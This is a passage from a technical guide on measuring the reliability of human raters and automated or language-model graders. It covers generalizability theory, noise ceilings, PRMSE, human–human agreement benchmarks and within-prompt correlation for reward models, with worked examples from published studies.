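Human raters are only one source of error. A score may also depend on the day, the question or the wording of the instructions. Generalizability theory extends the same decomposition to any number of such sources, which it calls facets. Researchers first estimate the variance components, then use them to predict the reliability of other designs, such as one with twice as many raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to human and machine scoring of a Chinese language exam and contrasts it with classical test theory, which assumes a single undivided error term.

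Generalizability theory has two main coefficients. The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, counts only errors that can change the order of the items, and the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, also counts shifts that affect every item equally. If raters are the only facet, these coefficients equal the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs, respectively.

Researchers can apply this analysis to automated graders by putting their scores in the table instead of human ones. Sunkavalli did so for the twelve language models in the audit of Brazilian essays. Differences between essays and their prompts accounted for 60% of the variance, and differences in severity between models for 17%. Because every model scored every essay more than once, Sunkavalli could also split the residual into stable disagreement about particular essays (14% of the total variance) and variation between runs (8%).

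Those components imply a correlation of about 0.72 between single runs of two different models, but no model's correlation with the human scores exceeded 0.56. The large essay component therefore shows that the models responded to similar features, but not that human graders valued those features. Noise in the human scores may account for some of the gap. Sunkavalli could not estimate how much, because each essay had only one set of human scores.

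#### Ratings of depression

Graders can also disagree so much that the items account for little of the variance. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had language models read 189 interviews and estimate each participant's answers to an eight-item depression questionnaire. The variance analysis covered all 330 combinations of 11 models, five wordings of the instructions, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript.

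| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model-by-format interaction | 15.8% |
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Participant-by-model interaction | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The dependability of a single configuration was 0.11, so a participant's score depended far more on the choice of model, wording and format than on stable differences between participants. In 86 new interviews, participants accounted for 13.0% of the variance and the model for 26.2%.

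Much of this error came from severity and did not affect the ranking of participants. The supplement gives both coefficients for scores averaged over the two transcript versions:

| Averaged over | $E\rho^2$ (ranking) | $\Phi$ (actual score) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one wording, one format | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| One model, all wordings and formats | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| All 11 models, one wording, one format | 0.73 | 0.32 |
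| All models, wordings and formats | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Asking many models once each helped much more than asking one model in many ways. The average over all 330 configurations was fairly reliable for ranking but explained only 53% of the variance in participants' own questionnaire totals.

The difference between the coefficients also appeared in screening decisions. Lin looked at configurations that ranked participants reasonably well, meaning that a participant who screened positive on the questionnaire had at least a 70% chance of scoring above one who did not. Pairs of these configurations gave opposite decisions for 40% of participants when both used the standard cut-off, and for 18% when each instead selected the same number of highest-scoring participants.

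These figures do not apply to language models in general. The models had at most 21 billion parameters, and Lin scored the probabilities they assigned to each answer without letting them reason first. The grid also included deliberately awkward choices, such as reversing the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day". With digits as the only answer format, the model component was still 2.4 times the participant component, down from 2.8. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study cannot show whether people would have agreed more.

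#### Scores for whole systems

The share also depends on what the researchers want to measure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured AI systems instead of individual answers. Its main design had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) and nine language-model judges that scored every answer three times. On questions from MT-Bench and from AlpacaEval 2, a similar set of open-ended prompts, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variance in scores.

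A small share does not make a comparison hopeless, because benchmarks average over many questions. On MT-Bench, one judge and 30 questions gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.46. Adding questions helps only up to a point. If a judge likes one system's style more than other judges do, that preference recurs on every question and does not average out. With one judge and unlimited questions, the coefficient approaches

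$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the system component and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the disagreement between judges about particular systems. This limit was 0.60 on MT-Bench with all nine judges. It rose to 0.80 when Anand removed a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Lin's percentages likewise depend on which configurations the study included, so a report of variance components should list the graders as well as the items.

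### What repeated runs of one judge can show

A cheaper design runs a single judge many times on the same answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found low reliability across such runs, with ratings "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score two answers to each of 29 questions on a ten-point scale, 50 times per answer. With each run treated as a rater, the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 55.3% of the variance was between questions and 44.7% was within them.

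Yagubyan attributes the 55.3% to "genuine quality differences" between the answers, and the rest to random noise in the judges. The design cannot support the first claim, because a judge that always overrates confident answers will do so in all 50 runs, and the calculation will count its bias as a difference between answers.

In the running example, the residual again consists of 0.20 stable disagreement and 0.10 chance. If one person rates the items repeatedly, the stable disagreement counts as variance between items, and severity adds no variance. The share of variance between items is then (0.60 + 0.20)/0.90 = 0.89, although the consistency between two different raters is only 0.67.

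The share would also change with the judge's settings. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's output vary between runs. In the pairwise comparisons, lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%. If a judge gave each answer the same score on every run, all the variance in its scores would lie between answers. Yagubyan's interpretation would then imply that all of this variance reflected genuine quality, even if the judge scored answers by their length.

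The between-question share also depends on the choice of questions and answers. The 29 questions covered tasks from coding to ethics, and a judge may give higher marks for some tasks. Yagubyan also chose pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Adding some poor answers would increase the between-question share even if the judge stayed the same.

Some of the 44.7% may not be noise either. This pooled figure is larger than the error shares implied by the two ICCs (42.5% and 22.6%), so it probably includes differences between the two judges or between the two answers to a question. If it includes differences between answers, some of what Yagubyan calls noise would be genuine differences in quality.

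The study does support the narrower conclusion that a single run could not reliably separate the two answers. Yagubyan puts the typical variation within a question at 0.60 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average gap between the answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. But no people rated these answers, so the study cannot show whether the judges' stable preferences matched human ones.

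In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested a similar problem on answers with known correct marks. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers by including or omitting points from a ten-point checklist, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 which points each answer contained. The consistency of the judge's marks across the checklist, measured by the yes/no version of Cronbach's alpha, was 0.522. A perfect judge would have scored 0.523, the alpha of the correct marks, so the low value does not show that the judge was unreliable.

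In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same error rate of 4.72%, depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. With one judge and one prompt, errors that the judge repeats within an answer are counted in the answer component, and no later calculation can separate them. Zhu recommends comparing the judge with known correct marks or varying the wording of its instructions. In a small test by Yagubyan, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which suggests that the second check is worthwhile.

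Even the estimate of random noise can be wrong. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeat requests initially returned a stored copy of the first response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

Anand also compared reliability with human agreement, using article summaries that experts had rated. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

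## How much a grader could explain, and how one human compares

In the running example, even a perfect grader could explain only 60% of the variance in single ratings, because the rest came from the raters. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling, and they can calculate it from the reliability of the human ratings, which is the share of rating variance that comes from true scores. Knowing the ceiling helps them tell a weak grader from a good one compared against noisy ratings. They can also work out how well a single human would do on the same test.

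### Attenuation

Write each human rating as $H=T+E$, where $T$ is the item's true score and $E$ is the error. Suppose the errors average zero for every item and have nothing to do with the grader's scores. The grader's scores then vary with the ratings only through the true scores, so $\mathrm{Cov}(G,H)=\mathrm{Cov}(G,T)$. But the errors still widen the spread of the ratings. With reliability $\rho=s_T^2/s_H^2$, the correlation becomes

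$$\mathrm{Cor}(G,H)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,T)}{s_G\,s_H}=\mathrm{Cor}(G,T)\,\frac{s_T}{s_H}=\mathrm{Cor}(G,T)\,\sqrt{\rho}.$$

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this result, the attenuation formula, in 1904. A perfect grader has a correlation of 1 with the true scores, so its correlation with the ratings is $\sqrt{\rho}$ and its r² is $\rho$, the highest values possible for a grader that meets the assumptions. Dividing a grader's observed correlation with the ratings by $\sqrt{\rho}$ gives the corrected, or disattenuated, correlation, which is an estimate of its correlation with the true scores.

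In the running example, the item variance is 0.60 and the residual variance is 0.30, so the consistency ICC is 0.67 for one rater and 0.89 for the average of four. When the same people rate every item, these ICCs are the reliabilities of the ratings and therefore the upper limits on r². The upper limits on the correlation are their square roots, 0.82 and 0.94.

Some automated graders are noisy too, giving different scores on different runs. Spearman's full formula also multiplies by the square root of the grader's reliability. Correcting for the grader's noise estimates how well the average of infinitely many runs would do. Someone who plans to run the grader once should correct only for the noise in the human ratings.

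### Adding raters

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability of one rater, $\rho_1$:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}.$$

The table applies it to the running example. The last column follows a single grader that explains 75% of the variance in true scores.

| Raters averaged | Reliability (highest r²) | Highest correlation | r² of the 75% grader |
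|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A team with ten raters would report that this grader explains 71% of the variance, while a team with one rater would report 50%.

Researchers can also use the formula to estimate reliability. They randomly split each item's raters into two halves, average the ratings in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Setting $k=2$ then converts this split-half correlation into the reliability of the full average.

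### Ceilings for correlation and for variance

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a system that predicts how safe a street feels. One model writes a description of a photograph of the street, and a classifier uses the description to assign the street to one of three risk classes. In 70 sessions, participants gave 3,669 ratings of 494 images from Huddersfield, England, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people's ratings of the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The system's classes correlated with the average ratings at 0.262.

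The split-half correlation was 0.356, which gives a reliability of 2 × 0.356/1.356 = 0.525. The ceiling for the correlation is the square root of the reliability, or 0.725. Parkinson and colleagues report 0.737, which would require a reliability of 0.543. The slip makes little difference, because 0.262 is about 36% of either ceiling.

The system explains about 13% of the explainable variance, since its r² is 0.069 and the highest possible r² is 0.525. The earlier percentage, more than a third, compares correlations, so it can make the system seem to capture more of the variance than it does. Both percentages are correct on their own scales, but mixing the scales produces meaningless ones. Dividing the correlation of 0.262 by the reliability of 0.525 gives 50%, and dividing the r² of 0.069 by the correlation ceiling of 0.725 gives less than 10%.

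Rater noise also cannot explain a result far below the noise ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues tried a second version of the system that had scored 44% higher on their benchmark, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.250, no better than the first version's. They suggest that a shared external constraint held both versions back. That constraint cannot be rater noise, since both correlations were barely a third of the ceiling. A better explanation, which they also offer, is that both versions learned from only 49 images, taken in a different country under a different protocol.

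Extrapolating to other numbers of raters adds uncertainty because some images had many more ratings than others. The mean was 7.4 ratings per image and the median was five, but 16 images had about 64 each. A reliability of 0.525 implies a single-rating reliability of 0.13 if every image had 7.4 ratings, and 0.18 if every image had five.

### PRMSE and double-scored items

A corrected correlation ignores errors in the level and spread of a grader's scores, as any correlation does. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) includes them. It is raw R² with true scores in place of ratings:

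$$\mathrm{PRMSE}=1-\frac{E[(T-G)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

Under the same assumptions as before, raw R² against the ratings equals PRMSE multiplied by the ratings' reliability.

Nobody can observe true scores, but researchers can estimate PRMSE if two people scored at least some of the items. When two people scored all of them, the calculation in RSMTool's documentation has three steps:

1. Estimate the error variance of a single rating as half the average squared difference between the two human scores.
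2. Calculate the grader's mean squared error against the average of the two scores, then subtract half the error variance.
3. Calculate the variance of those averages, and again subtract half the error variance.

The PRMSE is one minus the ratio of the second result to the third. In the running example, the average squared difference between two raters is 0.60 once severity is set aside, so the error variance is 0.30. The averages have a variance of 0.75. If a grader's mean squared error against them is 0.30, its R² is 1 − 0.30/0.75 = 0.60. Subtracting 0.15 from both the mean squared error and the variance gives a PRMSE of 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. This is the 75% grader from the table.

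When only some items have two scores, the general formula takes the error variance from those items and the other quantities from the whole sample. Like raw R², PRMSE can be negative. A value above 1 usually means too few items were double-scored to estimate the error variance.

*Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares, 2024) describes PRMSE as the R² for predicting true scores from observed scores, and reliability as the R² for the reverse prediction. The two are equal when the best predictions follow a straight line in both directions, so a rater with a reliability of 0.67 predicts 67% of the variance in true scores, after the best rescaling. Human raters and automated graders can therefore be compared on the same scale.

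### A simulation with known true scores

PRMSE comes from educational testing. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, credit it to a 2008 paper by Haberman. They tested it on simulated data with known true scores for 10,000 responses, along with 25 simulated automated graders and 200 simulated human raters. The raters formed four groups, with average correlations between raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80.

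They first compared one grader, which had an R² of 0.80 against the true scores, with averages of two raters from each group. Its mean correlation with those averages was 0.69 for the least consistent raters and 0.86 for the most consistent. The attenuation formula predicts both figures. The grader's correlation with the true scores was about 0.91, and the average of two raters who correlate at 0.40 has a reliability of 0.57. Multiplying 0.91 by the square root of 0.57 gives 0.69.

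Across the four groups, the grader's R² varied from 0.43 to 0.71, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. Loukina and colleagues then gave each of the 25 graders a different pair of raters, as if 25 teams had published separate studies. The usual measures could not reliably separate the medium, good and near-perfect graders, but PRMSE ranked the graders in line with their known quality.

Estimating PRMSE precisely requires many double-scored responses. With 100 double-scored responses and the least consistent raters, the estimates for one grader ranged over more than a point. With 1,000, they ranged over 0.24 points for those raters and 0.06 for the most consistent. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-scored responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65. Precision depends on the number of double-scored responses rather than their percentage of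 the sample. Many studies of language-model judges have only a few hundred items, although using more than two raters per item helps to estimate the error variance.

The simulation's conditions favoured PRMSE because the raters' errors were random by design. Loukina and colleagues also point out that PRMSE does not fully solve the problem of comparing graders tested on different sets of items.

### How high PRMSE should be

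A common rule requires an automated grader's scores to correlate at least 0.70 with human scores. Casabianca and colleagues give the reason for this minimum, which is that a correlation of 0.70 explains roughly half the variance in the human scores. That amounts to 54% of the true-score variance if the human ratings have a reliability of 0.90, 70% if their reliability is 0.70, and 98% if it is 0.50.

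To find a sensible minimum for PRMSE, Casabianca and colleagues studied an English proficiency test for schoolchildren. They chose one short writing question whose automated scores had a PRMSE of 0.986. They then made those scores worse in several ways and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. This table shows how many pupils stayed at the performance level that they would have reached if a person had scored the question:

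| Change to the automated scores | PRMSE | Same level, full test | Same level, shortest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Stretched the scores | 0.678 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Raised every score | 0.661 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Added random noise | 0.464 | 96.8% | 90.0% |

The full test had 32 questions, so one badly scored question mattered little. On the shortest version, which had 16, stretching the scores gave almost the same PRMSE as raising them, but raising them changed many more pupils' levels. PRMSE alone therefore does not determine how much harm a grader's errors will do.

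Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum for PRMSE unless other evidence supports the grader. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider how much the automated scores count towards the result and what depends on that result. They studied a single question, so these thresholds are rough guides.

### Human–human agreement as a benchmark

Many studies judge a grader by whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This is a low bar because both human scores contain noise. Two equally reliable raters correlate at $\rho_1$, which is 0.67 in the running example, but a perfect grader would correlate at 0.82 with either of them.

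To correlate at 0.67 with one rater, a grader needs a correlation of only 0.67/0.82 = 0.82 with the true scores. Squaring that gives 0.67, so a grader can beat human–human agreement while missing almost a third of the true-score variance. If researchers compare the grader with an average of four raters but compare the humans one against one, the grader needs a correlation of just 0.71 with the true scores and could miss half their variance.

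Noisy raters also make a grader look better by comparison. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the same grader beat human–human agreement by about 0.05 when the raters were consistent and by about 0.30 when they were not. Although a grader can exceed human–human agreement, it is a reasonable benchmark if the grader will replace one rater, because that rater also misses a third of the true-score variance.

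In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Masaki Uto sets out three reference values for essays with two human scores. The theoretical ceiling is the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of a perfect grader against the average of the two scores. The human-like ceiling is the QWK of a grader with as much random error as one human. The third is the QWK between the two humans' scores. Uto calculated all three for two public collections. ASAP contains student essays on eight prompts, and ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners, scored on six traits.

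| Reference value | Formula | Running example | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | at most $\rho_1$ | 0.67 | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$ | 0.73 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | $\sqrt{\rho_2}$ | 0.89 | 0.926 | 0.816 |

Here $\rho_2$ is the reliability of the two-rater average. The formulas assume that the grader's scores have the same mean and spread as the human averages, so QWK equals the correlation.

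Uto also trained a grader based on BERT, an older language model. On ASAP, its average QWK was 0.752, almost the same as human–human agreement. Its average correlation was 0.759, and dividing by the theoretical ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.82, so the grader did not explain about a third of the true-score variance. On ELLIPSE, its average QWK was higher than human–human agreement (0.538 versus 0.501), but it did not explain about half of the true-score variance. Two stronger published systems had average QWKs of 0.817 on ASAP and 0.685 on ELLIPSE, above the human-like ceilings. These comparisons are approximate because the systems' developers used somewhat different targets or test essays.

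### Comparing a grader with each rater

When many people rate the same items, researchers can measure how reliable each rater is instead of assuming that all raters are equally reliable. In a leave-one-rater-out comparison, they correlate each rater's scores with the average of everyone else's. Including the rater's own scores in that average would inflate the correlation, because those scores would be partly compared with themselves. In the running example with four raters, one person's correlation with the average of the other three is 0.76, but it rises to 0.87 if the average includes that person's own scores.

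Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use both this comparison and a noise ceiling. They asked 304 people how strongly they associated phrases such as "a defined jawline" with women, men or non-binary people. The average leave-one-out correlation shows how well a typical person matches the consensus, and the square root of the reliability of the average ratings shows how well a perfect predictor could. People agreed most about women and least about non-binary people, so a language model with the same correlation for both would be closer to its ceiling for non-binary people.

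#### A speaking test with 80 raters

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used unusually detailed human data. About 80 trained raters had each scored 140 recordings of role-play conversations in English. Uehara, who works for a technology company, analysed the 130 recordings that had usable audio and came from second-language speakers. The grader combined timing measures, such as pauses and speech rate, with one fluency score from a language model. It was not trained on the human ratings.

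Uehara reports rank correlations, which compare only the order of the speakers. The grader's correlation with the consensus on fluency was 0.818, higher than that of 81% of the individual raters. The raters' own correlations with the consensus had a mean of 0.621, a median of 0.733 and a maximum of 0.88. The average correlation between pairs of raters was only 0.393.

The average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979, so a grader's correlation with it could be at most 0.99. Uehara puts the grader at about 83% of that maximum. Squaring this corrected correlation gives 68%, so the grader missed about a third of the explainable variance, even though it beat four out of five trained raters. The 68% is approximate because it describes ranks instead of scores. The "single-human ceiling" in the title is the average rater's correlation, a benchmark that a grader can exceed.

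#### How many raters a grader is worth

The Spearman–Brown formula can also express a grader's performance as a number of human raters. If $P$ is the grader's squared correlation with true scores, its scores are as good as the average of

$$k=\frac{P\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-P)}$$

raters. The 75% grader in the running example is worth 1.5 raters, and one that explains half the true-score variance is worth half a rater.

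The number of human raters the speaking grader is worth depends on which raters it is compared with. Uehara estimates a reliability of 0.371 for a single rater, which makes the grader worth about 3.7 raters. But some very inconsistent raters pulled that average down, and the median rater was much more reliable. The grader is worth about 1.8 raters of median reliability. A school that trains and selects its raters should expect the lower figure, or less.

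Researchers also need to treat the grader and the humans alike. The formula uses squared correlations, which allow rescaling. Without rescaling, one human's ratings in the running example have a PRMSE of 0.50 instead of 0.67, because their error variance is 0.30 and the true-score variance is 0.60. A program trained to minimise squared error tends to give scores pulled toward the average, which are already close to the best scale. Without rescaling, it can therefore have a higher PRMSE than a person who ranks the items equally well.

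### When the correction goes wrong

The attenuation formula assumes that each rater's errors are independent of the other raters' and of the grader's. Suppose the second marker of each essay sees the first marker's score and adjusts towards it, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their scores then differ less, so the estimated error variance falls from 0.30 to 0.15. A single rater's reliability appears to be 0.83 instead of 0.67. The 75% grader, which did not see the first score, appears to have a PRMSE of 0.60 instead of 0.75.

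If the grader makes the same errors as the raters, perhaps because both reward length, the corrected figure can instead be too high. Uto warns that biases shared by all raters can make the real ceiling lower than the calculated one. Whether they do depends on how the true score is defined. If it is the average rating from infinitely many comparable raters, it includes any bias they all share, and a grader can predict that bias. The ceiling still applies to predicting the raters' average opinion, but it is a poor guide to how well a grader could identify the correct rating.

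The choice of responses for double scoring can also cause large errors. Testing programmes sometimes get a second score only for difficult essays, where people disagree more. Suppose the error variance is 0.45 on those essays and 0.30 overall, and nearly all the other essays have one score. The 75% grader's mean squared error against single ratings is 0.45. Subtracting the difficult essays' error variance of 0.45 leaves zero, so the grader appears to have a perfect PRMSE of 1. For this reason, Loukina and colleagues advise choosing the double-scored responses at random. They also recommend spreading the work among many raters and checking that the two sets of human scores have similar means and variances.

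### When disagreement is not noise

The correction treats every difference between raters as error. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) challenge this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that rating instructions often allow more than one reasonable interpretation, so several ratings of the same item can be defensible. If raters must choose one, their differences partly reflect how each person resolved the ambiguity.

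Suppose half the raters give a blunt but accurate answer 2 out of 10 for helpfulness because they think helpfulness includes tact, and the other half give it 8 because they think it does not. The answer's true score is the average, 5, which nobody gave. A grader that gives it 5 receives full credit, while one that gives it 8 is off by three points, even though half the raters agree with it. Collecting more ratings would make the average more precise, but it would not make 5 a better description of any rater's view.

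The average is still a well-defined target when the two groups disagree. A grader that gives each item one score cannot match both groups, so the ceiling correctly limits how well it can predict their ratings. The average is also the right target for some purposes, such as finding out which of two systems people prefer overall. This justifies the calculation, but it doesn't justify calling the remaining variance error. A grader with a PRMSE of 1 would predict the average perfectly but could still miss some of what people think about the items.

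Repeat ratings by the same people show how much of their disagreement is noise. In the running example, 0.20 of the residual variance was stable disagreement, so a grader that learned one person's views could explain up to 89% of the variance in that person's ratings. A grader that predicts only the average could explain up to 67%. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every score they would consider reasonable, and counting a grader as wrong only when its score falls outside that set.

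In the perceived-safety study, Parkinson and colleagues asked participants whether they identified as a woman or girl, and those who did rated the streets as less safe on average in all three risk classes. This difference is useful for planning walking routes for women, but it is lost in the overall average and treated as error in the noise ceiling. The system's correlation was 0.261 with the average ratings of women and girls and 0.138 with those of everyone else who answered the question. The gap was not statistically significant, and part of it may come from the first group having more ratings per image (about 4.8, compared with 2.6). If a single rating had a reliability of 0.13 in both groups and the ratings were spread evenly over the images, the ceilings would be about 0.65 and 0.53, and the corrected correlations about 0.40 and 0.26.

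## Variance between prompts and variance within a prompt

The noise ceilings above treat all the items as one pool. In tests of language models, researchers usually collect several answers to each prompt, so the items come in groups. Tiwari's 300 answers, for example, came from 100 questions. Ratings in such a set vary both because some prompts are harder than others and because some answers to the same prompt are better than others. A grader can predict one kind of variation and miss the other completely.

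Write the human rating of answer $a$ to prompt $p$ as

$$H_{pa}=\mu+b_p+w_{pa},$$

where $b_p$ is how far the prompt's average rating is above or below the overall mean, and $w_{pa}$ is how far the answer is above or below its prompt's average. Suppose that $b_p$ has a variance of 0.8, $w_{pa}$ has a variance of 0.2 and the raters make no errors. The total variance is then 1.

### Two opposite graders

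A prompt-only grader gives every answer its prompt's average rating, $\mu+b_p$. Its scores have a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.8 with the ratings, so

$$r^2=\frac{0.8^2}{0.8\times 1}=0.80.$$

This result looks excellent even though the grader gives every answer to a prompt the same score. Its scores can't show which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and they can be computed without the answers.

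An offset grader gives each answer the score $w_{pa}+c_p$, where $c_p$ is a number that depends only on the prompt, has nothing to do with the ratings and has a variance of 2. The covariance with the ratings is 0.2 and the variance of the scores is 2.2, so

$$r^2=\frac{0.2^2}{2.2\times 1}\approx 0.02.$$

This grader puts every pair of answers to the same prompt in the right order, because both scores contain the same $c_p$.

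| | Prompt-only grader | Offset grader |
|---|---|---|
| r² over all answers | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Correct choices between two answers to one prompt | 50% (guessing) | 100% |
| Correlation between prompt averages | 1 | 0 |

The rescaling described earlier cannot improve the offset grader's r², because a straight line applies the same correction to every prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score raises r² to 0.20, which is the entire share of variance within prompts.

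A company could use the prompt-only grader to find the questions its chatbot handles badly. The offset grader is useful for picking the best of ten answers to one prompt, or the best of several critiques of one position text.

### Why reward models have prompt offsets

The offset grader may look contrived, but standard reward-model training permits exactly this pattern. The formula given earlier for the chance that one answer beats another is the Bradley–Terry model. Adding the same number $c$ to both rewards leaves it unchanged:

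$$\frac{e^{r_1+c}}{e^{r_1+c}+e^{r_2+c}}=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only the gap between rewards matters, so developers can add the same constant to every reward. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, as the notation in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) makes explicit. For example, developers could add 5 to every reward for one prompt and subtract 3 from every reward for another without changing any predicted choice.

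Training fits the model only to those choices, so it doesn't push the model to give higher scores to prompts that people find well answered. The offsets depend on other things, such as the network's starting values and how it generalises between prompts. They may happen to match the human averages, but they need not, so a low pooled r² is no evidence that the model ranks answers to the same prompt badly.

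*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "reward centering", or subtracting a running mean from the rewards, among the common adjustments to reward models. Subtracting the same mean for all prompts shifts every reward equally, so the differences between prompts remain.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model used to improve another model only has to preserve the correct order of answers. By that standard, the offsets do no harm. But they matter if a developer applies one threshold to answers from many prompts, for example to keep only high-scoring answers as training data. With the offset grader, the threshold would mostly select answers to prompts with high offsets.

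### Accuracy and deviance for pairs

Since the offsets cancel within a pair, researchers often replace r² with accuracy, the percentage of pairs that the grader puts in the same order as people do. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves within each prompt, accuracy depends on the within-prompt correlation $\rho_w$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho_w}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.5, which explains 25% of the variance within prompts, corresponds to an accuracy of 67%.

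Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the difference between two ratings, so reversing answers rated 7.1 and 7.0 lowers it as much as reversing answers rated 9 and 2. A team can therefore raise a grader's accuracy by testing it on pairs with an obvious winner.

Deviance takes the size of the reward gap into account. It is minus twice the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices people made, which is twice the usual training loss. Comparing it with the deviance of a coin flip gives a counterpart to R²:

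$$D^2=1-\frac{\sum\log P(\text{observed choice})}{\sum\log\frac12}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores one answer 1 point above the other in each of ten pairs, and the higher-scoring answer is right in eight. The model's predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is right is 73% for each pair, so $D^2$ is 0.26. With 4-point gaps, accuracy would still be 80%, but the predicted probability would be 98% and $D^2$ would be −0.18. Like raw R², explained deviance can be negative when a grader ranks well but its scores are too extreme.

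Explained deviance also has a low ceiling when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the better answer in every pair, a model that predicts exactly that probability has a $D^2$ of only 0.28. The model with one-point gaps explains 26% of the deviance, which sounds low but is close to the best possible.

Pairwise data also leave out the overall level of quality. A prompt whose answers deserve ratings of 9 and 8 can produce the same choices as one whose answers deserve 2 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that the Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, so one of two equally good answers must still be chosen as the winner.

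### Correlation within prompts

With numerical ratings, researchers can measure agreement within prompts directly. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes three ways to correlate scores in machine translation, where many systems translate the same passages. Researchers can correlate all the scores at once, calculate a correlation for each source passage and average the results, or do the same for each system. For language models, the equivalent of grouping by passage is to calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results.

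Averaging per-prompt correlations works badly when each prompt has few answers. With two answers, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the average is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Under the bell-curve assumption, a true within-prompt correlation of 0.5 would then average only 0.33. Correlations from three or four answers are still very erratic, and the correlation is undefined for a prompt whose answers all have the same rating.

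Repeated-measures correlation avoids the averaging. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe it for studies that measure each person several times. The method fits parallel lines with one common slope and a separate intercept for each person, or here for each prompt. An equivalent procedure is to subtract each prompt's average from its scores and its ratings, pool what is left and calculate a single correlation:

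$$r_{rm}=\frac{\sum (G_{pa}-\bar G_p)(H_{pa}-\bar H_p)}{\sqrt{\sum (G_{pa}-\bar G_p)^2\,\sum (H_{pa}-\bar H_p)^2}}.$$

The offset grader gets 1. The prompt-only grader gets no value, because its scores do not vary within prompts.

The correlation within groups can have the opposite sign to the pooled correlation. Bakdash and Marusich reanalysed a visual search experiment in which 11 people each completed four blocks of trials. The correlation between reaction time and accuracy was 0.38 over all 44 blocks, 0.59 across the people's averages, and −0.41 within people.

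With two answers per prompt, repeated-measures correlation avoids the bias of per-prompt averaging but is still imprecise. For $N$ prompts with $k$ answers each, it has $N(k-1)-1$ degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate. Fifty answers give 24 degrees of freedom when spread over 25 prompts and 44 when spread over five, although five prompts may represent the task poorly.

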